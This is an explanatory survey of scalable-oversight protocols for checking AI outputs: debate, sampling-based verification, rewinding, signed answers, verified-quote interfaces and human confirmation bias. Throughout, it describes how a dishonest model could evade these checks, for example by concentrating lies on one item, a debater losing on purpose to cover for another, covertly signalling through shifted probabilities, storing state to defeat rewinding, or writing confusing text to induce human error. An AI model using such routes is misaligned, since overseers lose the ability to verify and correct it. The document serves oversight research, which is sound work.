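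$$1 - \left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^{191} \approx 0.95.$$

The number of runs depends heavily on how large a majority Alice claims. These figures assume the same share at all three levels:

| Share of sub-claims Alice says are true | $\rho$ | Chance of a catch per run, at least | Runs for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| 75% | 3 | 1 in 27 | 80 |
| 67% | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 60% | 6 | 1 in 216 | 646 |
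| 55% | 11 | 1 in 1,331 | 3,986 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |

Each run that reaches the bottom of the tree needs one human judgement, so 191 runs need up to 191. Alice also has to answer 99 sub-claims at each of three levels per run, or almost 57,000 over all the runs. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could settle the same tree with a single human judgement, but the debaters' work would then grow with all 970,299 questions. In the new protocol, Bob might save human time by predicting the person's answer at the end of each run and asking for a judgement only if he expects the person to disagree with Alice, though how well this works would depend on the accuracy of his predictions.

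Repetition also magnifies human error, which the theorem ignores because it assumes the person's answer is correct. If people misjudge 1% of the final sub-claims, an honest Alice loses at least one of 191 runs about 85% of the time. Counting her losses helps little, because she would lose about two runs on average, while a dishonest Alice might lose only four or five. People would have to be wrong much less often than once in 64 judgements, or someone would have to recheck every loss.

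### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that this cost is close to the minimum, as long as human judgement is a black box. If every split in a tree has a $\rho$ of at least some value, Bob and the judge together need at least

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

questions to the human-judgement oracle to be right with probability $1-\varepsilon$. For $\rho = 4$, three levels and 95% reliability, that is 58 questions, compared with 191 runs. The bound for arguments in which every step has to hold is the special case where $\rho$ equals the number of sub-claims. Bob's predictions of human answers count as questions too, so the bound limits the total work of checking and not just the work that people do.

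The bound holds even if Bob and the judge can ask Alice anything they like. If they put only $m$ questions to the oracle, there is always a set of answers at the bottom of the tree that would reverse the conclusion if they were different, and that Bob and the judge check with probability at most $m/\rho^d$. Unless they check one of these answers, they can't distinguish a world in which Alice is right from one in which she is wrong. This is true for every tree, so Bob can't beat the bound by getting an easy one.

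The bound assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different. If the company sent out 300 shipments under the same licence, one judgement about that licence could settle all of them. To improve on the bound in general, a protocol must assume that human answers are related in some way, so that one answer gives information about others. The methods behind IP = PSPACE require knowing exactly how the judge works, and Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could adapt them to human judgement. They hope that a weaker assumption might be enough, or that Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

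Barnes similarly hopes for a protocol that detects when the debaters could easily tell which branch of an argument contains a flaw. For example, mathematicians can often judge a proposed lemma quickly because they understand the concepts behind it. The lower bound implies that debaters can't get that kind of insight just by predicting human answers one at a time.

### Which arguments are robust

An argument can have a small $\rho$ without much evidence. If Alice says that the company broke the law with one shipment, number 118, and her conclusion is false, Bob knows exactly where the lie is, and $\rho$ is 1. If she says that all 300 shipments had a licence, a decisive lie could be about any one of them, and $\rho$ is 300. Even the finding of guilt can become fragile one level down, because "no licence covered shipment 118" may depend on every page of the file.

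Surveys of evidence suit these protocols best. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a small $\rho$ in empirical science and in legal arguments, where many uncertain pieces of evidence add up. But the evidence has to clearly favor one side. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim, an honest Alice has to report that split, and she loses.

The rule for combining the evidence must also be right. A majority of papers can be wrong together, perhaps because they all used the same flawed test, or because journals turned down studies that found no effect. Alice may then describe every paper truthfully, and Bob will find no lies in the papers he picks at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to turn a fragile argument into a stable one by taking majority votes over many independent pieces of evidence for each claim. But their protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, and if it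 isn't, even soundness can fail. An unreviewed forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, points out that if the errors in each pair of pieces have a correlation of only 0.01, averaging a million pieces is no more reliable than averaging about 100 independent ones.

Long proofs, at the other extreme, fail if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove their mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

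Security claims are just as fragile and usually have no such proof. If an app is safe only when none of its 20,000 lines contains a hole, $\rho$ is 20,000. Bob then needs about 60,000 random picks for a 95% chance of finding a single bad line, so reading all the code would be quicker. Extra safeguards help at the top level. If any two of three are enough to stop an attack, $\rho$ for that step is only 1.5. But the claim that a particular safeguard has no hole is as fragile as before.

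For many questions, it is hard to tell whether an argument could survive a few wrong steps. Pfau suggests testing debaters on questions like "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where they can see the textbook's proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

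## Checking a single system when no truthful opponent can be assumed

The theorems about debate show that an honest debater can defeat a liar, but they don't cover a debate between two liars, so the judge has to assume that at least one of the systems will argue for the truth. Chen and colleagues find this the most worrying of debate's assumptions.

The two systems might share an error. Suppose both wrongly believe that a licence for water pumps also covers vacuum pumps. Alice says that all 300 shipments had a licence, Bob checks them and finds nothing to dispute, so the judge never hears about the vacuum pumps. Irving and colleagues suggested using the same model for both debaters to keep them evenly matched, but that also makes shared errors more likely.

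Alice and Bob might also share an aim. If training has made both systems prefer to clear the company, Bob can lose on purpose by challenging a shipment he knows is fine. To the judge, this looks like an honest debate that Alice won.

Supporters of debate rely on the zero-sum game, rather than on models being truthful by nature, to give Bob a reason to expose Alice's lies. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater wins whatever the liar does, so training that rewards winning should favour honesty. This is a reasonable answer only if Bob wants to win and can recognise a bad licence. It also depends on the training having worked, because Bob gives up no reward by deliberately losing a single important debate after training.

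### What one system can prove alone

In an interactive proof with one prover, the judge has no Bob and relies on asking Alice things she couldn't foresee. A simple check of this sort, known as Freivalds' test, works for multiplying tables of numbers. Alice claims that a table $C$ is the product of two tables $A$ and $B$, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The usual method of multiplying them takes a billion multiplications. The judge instead picks a random list $r$ of 1,000 zeros and ones, and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes a few million steps. If even one entry of $C$ is wrong,

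$$\Pr[A(Br) = Cr] \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

After ten random lists, a wrong table gets through less than once in a thousand times.

The test works because the judge knows the rules of arithmetic. The far more general result IP = PSPACE also requires the judge to know how the computation works, so it doesn't carry over to human judgement.

No other method can fill this gap for every black box. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. The company's 300 shipments show the reason. Suppose only a lawyer can say whether a shipment had a valid licence, and Alice falsely claims that all of them did. She can take the program that an honest Alice would run and feed it one false answer, "valid", for shipment 118. Everything she then tells the judge is exactly what an honest Alice would say if shipment 118 were fine. The judge can notice the difference only by asking the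 lawyer about that shipment. If the judge asks about $k$ shipments and the lie is equally likely to concern any of them, it survives with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{k}{300}.$$

To push this down to one third, the judge has to ask about 200 shipments.

An honest Bob would have named shipment 118. Assuming instead that Alice has limited computing power doesn't help, because her lie takes almost no computation. Guan and colleagues cite impossibility results of this general kind going back to 1988, some of which hold even if every dishonest prover is computationally limited.

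### Plans that survive wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting which computations a judge will check. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-*robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the black box's answers are wrong. This resembles the stability condition for debates, but it counts errors across the whole plan instead of at each split. To defend a false conclusion, Alice must falsify more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all the answers, so a random sample of answers will probably include a false one.

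When later questions depend on earlier answers, Guan and colleagues count an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the plan actually reached. If a false first answer sends a literature search to the wrong database, that counts as one error even though it changes every later question, so a plan that depends this heavily on its first answer is hardly robust.

For robust plans, the cheapest protocol in Chen and colleagues' paper goes like this:

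1. Alice carries out the plan and records every question to the human-judgement oracle with its answer.
2. She sends the judge a short fingerprint of the record, computed with a cryptographic hash function. She can later reveal any single entry and prove that it matches the fingerprint, but she can't feasibly replace it with a different one.
3. She proves, using a protocol that Kilian published in 1992, that she knows a complete record that fits the fingerprint and that its answers would lead the plan to her conclusion.
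4. The judge picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random. Alice reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to a person.
5. The judge accepts if every answer matches.

Step 3 involves no human judgement, because it takes the answers in the record as given. Step 4 tests whether those answers are real. If the conclusion is false, the chance that the sample contains only true answers is at most

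$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%.$$

The plan for the review of caffeine studies needed 6,000 expert judgements, which would take 1,000 hours. If the plan is 5%-robust, the judge needs only 40 of them, which take less than seven hours. A sample of 60 would reduce the chance of missing the lies to below 5%.

But 5% robustness means that the conclusion survives any 300 wrong judgements, including the 300 that do the most damage. Suppose 250 of the 2,000 papers pass the screening. Alice can leave the review with no evidence by falsely reporting a clear flaw in each of those 250, so the conclusion isn't 5% robust. If the conclusion survives only 30 wrong judgements, the judge needs 400 answers.

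Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues think a conclusion wouldn't mean much if it depended on every human answer being right. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

However, simple repetition doesn't work for the 300 licences. If the judge's plan asks three lawyers about each shipment, there are 900 answers, and two false ones about the same shipment are enough to hide it. Alice now has to falsify only one answer in 450, instead of one in 300. With more lawyers per shipment, the fraction approaches one in 600. Repetition protects against scattered human errors, but a liar can concentrate the false answers on one shipment. Chen and colleagues leave open which tasks redundancy can make robust.

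The fingerprint is secure only against provers with realistic computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but it requires more work. In that version, the number of human answers grows with the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers, and the judge's running time depends on the size of the plan.

Another of their protocols restricts the black box instead of the plan. If a polynomial of low degree describes all of the box's answers, the judge needs to ask it only one question. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes her questions and another that encodes the answers, and the judge compares them with the black box at one random point. A false record almost certainly fails this test, for the same reason as in the proof of IP = PSPACE. The protocol also has the same limit, because an expert can't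 answer a question at a random point, although a database can if someone has converted it into a polynomial.

All these protocols require a judge who already has a plan and lacks only the time to carry it out. Chen and colleagues say they don't yet know how to handle tasks for which the judge has no plan, although those may be the tasks where people most need help. Follow-up work has so far made the existing approach more convenient. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) uses a standard cryptographic assumption to remove the back-and-forth between judge and prover, and also covers robust computations. One difficulty is keeping the sampled positions hidden from the prover as the computation grows.

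### Restoring the model to a saved state

The fingerprint stops Alice from changing her record once she knows which entries the judge will check. Guan and colleagues achieve this without cryptography by *rewinding* the AI model, their term for saving its state and restoring it later. Whoever controls the computer that runs the model can do this.

After Alice has worked through the plan, the judge saves her state and asks for entry 412. The judge then restores the saved state and asks for entry 3,077. Alice doesn't remember the first question when she answers the second, so she can't adjust one answer to fit the other. Each answer depends only on the saved state and the question, so her possible answers form a fixed record, as if she had written them all down before the judge chose where to look. Cross-examination in debate uses copies of a debater for the same purpose.

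The judge also has to confirm that the recorded answers lead to the conclusion, which can't be done by reading a few raw entries. Alice therefore encodes the answers and all the intermediate steps with an error-correcting code, which spreads even a small change over many positions. The judge tests the encoded record at a few positions, then checks about $1.8/\varepsilon$ of the answers against the black box. In the basic version, the judge accepts a false conclusion with probability at most 1/3, of which the sampling contributes 1/6 and two tests of the encoded record contribute 1/12 each.

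This guarantee holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider that an advantage now that AI systems are casting doubt on cryptographic assumptions. They cite an October 2026 preprint that gives a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, based on other AI-discovered results that are still under review. Rewinding can also reduce computation. When Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptography in an existing proof system called Flock with rewinding, the prover ran about twice as fast. Part of the gain comes from needing a smaller safety margin, because a liar gets only one attempt per run and can't keep trying in private until a lie works.

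Rewinding fails if Alice can store anything outside the saved state. Writing "the judge has already asked about entry 412" in a shared file would be enough to break the guarantee. So the judge has to control the machine or trust whoever does, and must cut the model off from other storage while it answers. A regulator who uses a model over the internet can't do this alone. Guan and colleagues suggest trusted hardware or a virtual machine. They also don't count the work of saving and restoring, though each restore of a real model means copying its state.

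### The digit experiment again

Guan and colleagues tested the resources their protocol requires, using as the black box the kind of judge from the 2018 debate experiment, a classifier that receives six pixels of a handwritten digit. Each plan consists of asking the classifier whether it detects, say, a 5 in each of many random sets of six pixels from one image, then taking the majority answer. The plans ranged from 256 questions to $2^{26}$, or about 67 million.

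The judge had to ask a median of about 76 questions, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size. At the largest size, that is about 840,000 times fewer than the number in the plan itself. The median hardly changes because it depends on the plan's robustness, and the typical plan could tolerate about 31% wrong answers at every size. Guan and colleagues required that a false conclusion get through less than once in a trillion runs. For a plan that tolerates only 1% wrong answers, meeting the same standard would take about 2,800 questions.

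The results for computing time were weaker. The judge took less time than carrying out the plan directly only once there were about seven million questions, and the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. These comparisons put the protocol at a disadvantage because the experiment looked up the classifier's answers in a table, which took almost no computing time. If each answer needed a person or a large model, the number of questions would matter much more.

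Guan and colleagues admit that the judge didn't need a prover for these plans. The judge could have found the majority answer by showing the classifier about as many random sets of pixels and counting the answers. A prover becomes useful when the plan processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and these plans do neither. Guan and colleagues also chose 50 images for which the smallest plan was robust, so the results don't show how often ordinary tasks are robust. The prover was a program written for the protocol, and it was honest in every reported run. Nobody has yet shown in practice that rewinding a language model exposes its lies.

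### Answers that carry a signature

Sampling can also reveal information that Alice is supposed to protect. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an employer who wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights. An AI system has written an assessment from the employee's medical records, and checking it takes a physician's judgement. The employer should learn that the assessment is correct but nothing else about the records. Cryptographers call a proof with this property *zero-knowledge*.

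They prove that this is impossible for black boxes in general, even if the judge may take much longer than the original computation. In another example, a company claims to have a secret molecule that passes a series of laboratory tests. A dishonest company could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed, and otherwise behave like an honest one. To expose this, the judge must have that molecule tested, and asking for the test reveals its structure. Debate doesn't solve the problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge, and if only the honest one knows it, the impossibility proof still applies.

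Having the black box sign its answers solves this problem. In the records case, the lawyer would attach a digital signature to each judgement, and Alice would prove that she has a signed answer to every question in the plan. The earlier lie about shipment 118 would then fail, because Alice can't forge the lawyer's signature on "valid". Chiesa and colleagues show that signatures make it possible to check any such computation quickly and in zero knowledge, without an honest opponent or a robust plan.

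The result assumes that collision-resistant hash functions exist, meaning functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. It also assumes that the signer signs only genuine answers and keeps the signing key private. The signer sees all the questions, so the method doesn't protect the secret from the signer.

Signatures save the judge's time but not the expert's. An honest Alice needs a signed answer to every question, so the lawyer has to assess all 300 shipments, and the caffeine expert has to spend the full 1,000 hours. The method suits black boxes that need little time or compute to answer, such as a database or a model on trusted hardware that signs its outputs.

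### When the person checking makes mistakes

The protocols for robust plans treat the human answer as correct by definition. In practice, as with random audits, one mistake by the expert can lead to an honest record being rejected. Zhang and colleagues account for such mistakes in the model in their paper on deliberation between people and language models. The arrangement resembles consultancy, in which one system argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it, except that only passed checks count in favour of the claim.

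One example is a conference schedule that a language model says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random, and checks it against the original records. For instance, Lee can't give a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sit on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the list has $J$ requirements and the schedule violates at least one, a correct check finds a violation with probability at least $1/J$, whatever the model says about the schedule.

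Let $q$ be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and let $c$ be the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly. If every bungled check lets the false claim pass, the chance of passing is at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$ after each passed check. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chosen limit on the probability of accepting a false claim, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first. Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps that probability to at most $\delta$, even if the model adapts its replies to everything that has happened so far, so the rounds don't have to be independent.

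A second target limits how often the person rejects a true claim. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time and a true one passes 98% of the time, with human mistakes included:

| Checks required | False claim accepted | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.7% |

To accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, the person needs exactly five checks. With four, they accept too many false claims, and with six, they reject too many true ones.

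Human mistakes can make false claims pass and true claims fail. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly done check half the time, but the person does only 90% of checks correctly. If every mistake lets a false claim pass, $\bar{q}$ is 0.55. Five passes then give a score of 19.9, just short of the 20 needed for the 5% limit, so the person has to do a sixth check. If every mistake also makes a true claim fail, a true claim passes all six checks only 53% of the time.

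The first target is hard to reach unless each check has a good chance of exposing a false claim. Freivalds' test, which Zhang and colleagues also use as an example, has a chance of at least one half. If a schedule has 1,000 requirements and a single conflict, checking one requirement at random has only a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. The organiser would need 2,995 passed checks to meet the 5% limit, so it would be better to check every requirement once.

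Following a hunch also weakens the guarantee. If Lee's sessions look suspicious, the organiser will want to ask about them, but the guarantee can be based only on checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang and colleagues propose mixing hunches with random checks, with a fixed probability of doing a random check in each round. If that probability is one half and a random check exposes a false claim half the time, the guaranteed chance of exposing it falls to a quarter per round. The person then needs 11 passes, and a claim that passes each round 98% of the time passes all 11 only about 80% of the time. Following hunches may well catch more errors in practice, even though the guarantee excludes them.

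The most doubtful assumption is that $c$ holds whatever the model writes. A model could get a false claim accepted by answering at tedious length or presenting the evidence confusingly, so that the person makes more mistakes. Breaking a review into smaller checks should help, because each check is easier to do correctly. In a calculation by Zhang and colleagues about multiplying tables, five small random checks meet both targets, while doing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not. But they chose the figures for how demanding each task is rather than measuring them.

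The simulations used questions from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of very hard test questions. One language model defended an answer and another questioned it. For some pairs of models, the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for other pairs they weren't. In two further tests, the first model was told to defend a wrong answer, and the questioner rejected most of these defences. No humans took part, so the simulations don't measure how often people carry out such checks correctly.

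## What interfaces add to the check, and what they can hide

How often people check correctly depends partly on their tools. A regulator with 400 pages of company records might have a search box, links to particular pages, a program that confirms quotes, a summary, and a spreadsheet that adds up the invoices. These tools do five different jobs, and each leaves the regulator relying on something else:

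| Job | Example | What the judge no longer has to trust | What the judge still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | A search of the whole file for "licence" | A debater's choice of pages | That the search finds pages that say "permit" instead, and that the file is complete |
| Locate | A link to page 212, line 9 | A debater's description of that line | That no other page changes what the line means |
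| Authenticate | A program that compares a quote with the original records | A debater's copy of the words | That the quote is a fair sample, and that the records are true |
| Compress | A two-page summary | Nothing | The author of the summary, both for what is in it and for what is missing |
| Test | Code that adds up the invoices, or a proof checker | The argument for the result | That the test answers the right question |

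A summary saves time, but it doesn't reduce what the judge has to trust. If Alice types the query for a search, the judge still relies on her choice of pages. Even the judge's own search can miss an invoice that calls the pumps "samples", so an empty result is weak evidence of innocence.

A test can settle a point without any argument, but asking a model to clarify its answer isn't a test. In the scheme from Zhang and colleagues, the model's clarification can guide the next check but doesn't count towards the evidence score.

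All five jobs come up when someone reviews the record of an AI agent that has worked on a computer for a day and issued thousands of commands. A search for "delete" finds some of the risky commands. A log kept by the computer is better evidence than one the agent wrote, because the agent can't leave anything out of the computer's log. A summary might truthfully state that the agent removed some temporary files but omit that it also removed the audit log. Running the agent's finished program shows whether it works, but not what the agent did while building it.

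### How a verified quote works

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Their quote tool works like this:

1. A debater with access to the whole story writes an argument and puts tags around any words it presents as a quote.
2. A program looks for those words in the story. If they match a portion of it directly, the program labels the quote as verified. Otherwise it labels the quote as unverified.
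3. The judge sees the arguments with these labels, along with an instruction to trust only verified quotes.

A quote without tags counts as unverified. Each argument is limited to 150 words, so two debaters write at most 900 words over three rounds, about stories with a median length of roughly 7,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues enforced this limit strictly because the model judges preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse.

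The tool shows the judge that a quote may be invented, but the judge still has to act on the label. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite the instruction.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used a similar design with human debaters. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes, which were highlighted in yellow. One side of the judge's screen showed the debate, and the other showed all the quotes so far in the order they appear in the story. A judge could therefore see, for example, that a threat came after a theft, even if the debaters quoted the threat first. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so one round could reveal at most 1.8% of a typical story. A whole debate revealed 3.5% on average.

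The interface was also designed to hide each debater's latest turn from the judge until both had submitted theirs, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have given them away.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotes contribute by running debates with quotes only, with arguments only, and with both. Model judges did worse without quotes, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They did best with quotes alone, so adding the arguments made them less accurate overall. The researchers kept the arguments anyway, because people find a debate more natural to read that way. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes.

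### Genuine quotes that mislead

A program can confirm that words are in a document, but not that they mean what a debater claims. Suppose Alice quotes the director's email to show that he ordered an illegal export. He wrote, "Ship the pumps on Friday", but the sentence continues "if the licence has come through". Bob can quote the rest, and the judge will see that Alice left it out.

In one example from the 2018 digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the liar tries to pass off a 5 as a 6. It can reveal only real pixels, so it traces the curve at the bottom, which makes the digit look like a 6. The honest debater reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and the judge correctly chooses 5.

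A counter-quote works less well if the missing context is spread out. Suppose Alice quotes an email warning the director about the licence, but he never read the email. The best evidence may be that he didn't mention the warning in any of his next forty emails and kept asking questions it had already answered. Bob can't quote all of that in 250 characters, and if he describes the pattern in his own words, the judge has to trust him.

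The interface could automatically show some of the text around each quote. With 500 extra characters on each side of a 250-character quote, the judge would see the condition about the licence without Bob's help, but would have five times as much to read and still wouldn't see the forty emails.

Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge had picked the wrong answer. In 67% of these debates, the debater with the right answer had used evidence poorly. Often the debater left out a quote from the story that clearly proved the answer or disproved the opponent's claim. Some debaters repeated old quotes instead of presenting new ones. In 26% of the debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text. A debate could have more than one of these problems. Better debaters should reduce the first kind of error, but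 it's less clear that they would help when no short quote settles the question.

In consultancy, there is no opponent to supply a counter-quote, so the judge has to get it from the consultant. In 74% of the wrong consultancy judgements, the consultant was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence from them. Khan and colleagues point out that the judge can't easily tell an honest consultant who has no contrary evidence from a dishonest one who is hiding it.

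Showing judges more quotes doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In the experiment with human debaters, a consultant revealed an average of 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for two debaters together, yet judges were wrong more often with consultants. An opponent helps the judge partly through the text it chooses to show and partly through the claims it leaves unchallenged.

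Judges also have to give the opponent time to respond. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges could end a debate whenever they liked and lost a few points for each extra round. In 25% of the misjudged debates between people, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after switching sides. The paper suggests requiring at least one more round in both situations.

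### Rules that limit what debaters can say

Quote tools restrict the evidence, but debaters can also mislead with how they argue. In the 2018 game about cats and dogs, players could say anything, and only the single revealed pixel was guaranteed to be true. When OpenAI's team moved on to physics questions in 2019, it had no pixels to check, so it added rules about the argument itself, each in response to something that had gone wrong.

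In the early debates that Barnes and colleagues describe, the first problem was that judges struggled to keep track of which questions a dishonest debater had dodged. Under the new rules, each debater supports a position with two to four claims, using no more than 250 characters in total. The opponent then raises objections, and the debater must concede or contest each one. A contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

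A dishonest debater could also frame the problem misleadingly, by dividing it up in the wrong way and then making claims that were individually true. An honest debater who only attacked those claims tended to do badly, because the judge was still thinking about the problem in the opponent's terms. The team therefore had both debaters write their own cases at the same time and then attack each other's. Moving simultaneously was also meant to remove any advantage from going first or last.

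The team added cross-examination because dishonest debaters kept changing what a word meant, as with the iceberg. Barnes and colleagues also give a simpler example about counting the primes up to 20. The right answer is eight, but the dishonest debater says nine, claiming that there are five up to 10, including two "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, it does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has already counted 5 among the smaller primes. If it excludes 5, it contains only one. Cross-examination makes the debater choose one of the two meanings.

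To save space, debaters could give a number, such as (3), to an earlier piece of text and use the number from then on. The judge could trust that (3) always stood for exactly the same words, which made it a kind of verified quote from the debate itself.

A debater could still put a question to copies of the opponent about ten times and show the judge only the most useful answer. It was also unclear what a judge should conclude when the opponent conceded an objection. A debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to raise any objection that offers a better chance, and the opponent may find it safer to concede a bad objection than to stake the whole debate on it. Judges were instructed to treat a concession as a sign that the objection was probably valid, but Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was not quite right.

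The later debates with quotes dropped most of this structure. Their judges read the whole transcript and decided which answer it supported. Because honest debaters sometimes misread the story, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also dropped the 2018 idea that a debater caught lying should lose. Judges still usually ruled against an obvious liar.

### Explanations that don't help anyone check

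An explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. Fok and Weld (2024), cited by Zhang and colleagues, argue that AI assistance improves people's decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. By that standard, a well-written paragraph about why the company is guilty is of little use to the regulator. A licence number they can look up in a government register is much more useful, even without an explanation.

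In a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024), explanations from a language model made people more efficient but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. An explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so a judge can learn from it only by checking its content.

Some kinds of help have done better. According to the same review of earlier work, model-written critiques help people find flaws they would otherwise miss. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they accept an AI's answer, reduces overreliance more than explanations alone do.

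### Judges who have already seen the answer

In 91% of the story debates between people, the judge started out nearly undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. A regulator who has already read the AI's conclusion and knows that the AI is usually right starts from a very different position.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people in that position. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK and gave each of them 48 questions with two possible answers, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants did the following:

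1. They said how likely they thought each answer was.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct most of the time but not always. About half the participants also received a list of six questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check this particular answer.
3. They gave new probabilities.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, then gave their final probabilities.

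Participants with the list of questions got 73% right and those without it got 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people who accepted all its answers would have done just as well without any research.

The list may have failed because it wasn't very good. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had labelled "high priority", the figure was 55%. The list also seems to have made people slightly more doubtful of GPT-4's correct answers but no more doubtful of its wrong ones.

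More worryingly, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

That reasoning isn't always bad. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and the judge starts out 75% confident. If the search finds no contradiction, the judge should become about 80% confident, and if it finds one, only 33%. Averaged over the wrong answers, confidence should then fall, to

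$$0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 33\% \approx 66\%.$$

If people weigh what they find correctly, their average confidence in wrong answers shouldn't rise, even when the search is weak. Recchia and colleagues found that it did rise, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to pages that agreed with GPT-4, or to finding nothing against it. But their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right, so they weren't completely misled.

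Everyone in the study saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the results don't show how much harm came from seeing it first. Measuring that would have required some participants to do the research before reading the answer. The study tested a simple list of questions with laypeople and an old model, and Recchia and colleagues don't claim that it tells us much about stronger methods such as debate over several rounds.

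In a smaller experiment, they did show some participants one argument for each answer. The 192 participants answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, which got 75% right on its own. Participants who could only chat with it got 69%, significantly less than the model. Those who also saw an argument for each side got 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer, compared with 5.6 in the others, and they did best when they sent none. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That would raise the score but provide no oversight on the questions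 for which people need the model. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any new method with what people achieve when they see only the model's answer.

### A correct verdict reached with chosen truths

Even if the judge reaches the right verdict, the choice of evidence can influence what else the judge believes. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice can prove it in several ways. If she also wants the judge to think that the owner neglected maintenance, she can choose the proof that suggests this, even if all the evidence she shows is true.

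Holland and colleagues measure how much the judge could learn about such a side issue. Let $Q$ be the side issue, $X$ the original question, and $V$ everything the judge sees during the debate. Their measure is

$$\Psi = H(Q \mid X) - H(Q \mid V, X),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If neglect and bad weather are equally likely causes at the start, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the debate makes one of them 75% likely, about 0.81 bits remain, so the debate has revealed 0.19.

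An honest debate can accidentally reveal information that nobody asked for. Suppose four invoices each prove that a company broke the law. Three come from one of its two offices and one from the other, but the judge doesn't know which office has three. If Alice shows the judge one of the invoices at random, the judge can be 75% sure that most of them come from that invoice's office. Holland and colleagues describe a more abstract version of this example, and show that Alice can reveal more by searching one half of the material more often than the other.

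Their main result puts numbers on the strategy from the caffeine review, in which Alice slightly shifts the probabilities she states for human judgements. She adds $\Delta$ to each one if she wants to signal one thing about $Q$, and subtracts it to signal the other. If $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, where $d$ is the precision setting from the original protocol, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the plan itself answers "yes". Meanwhile, over $T$ steps, she reveals at least an amount proportional to

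$$H(Q \mid X) \cdot \min\{1, \Delta^2 T\}.$$

(Holland and colleagues write $\Delta T$ when they discuss this result, but the theorem has the square.)

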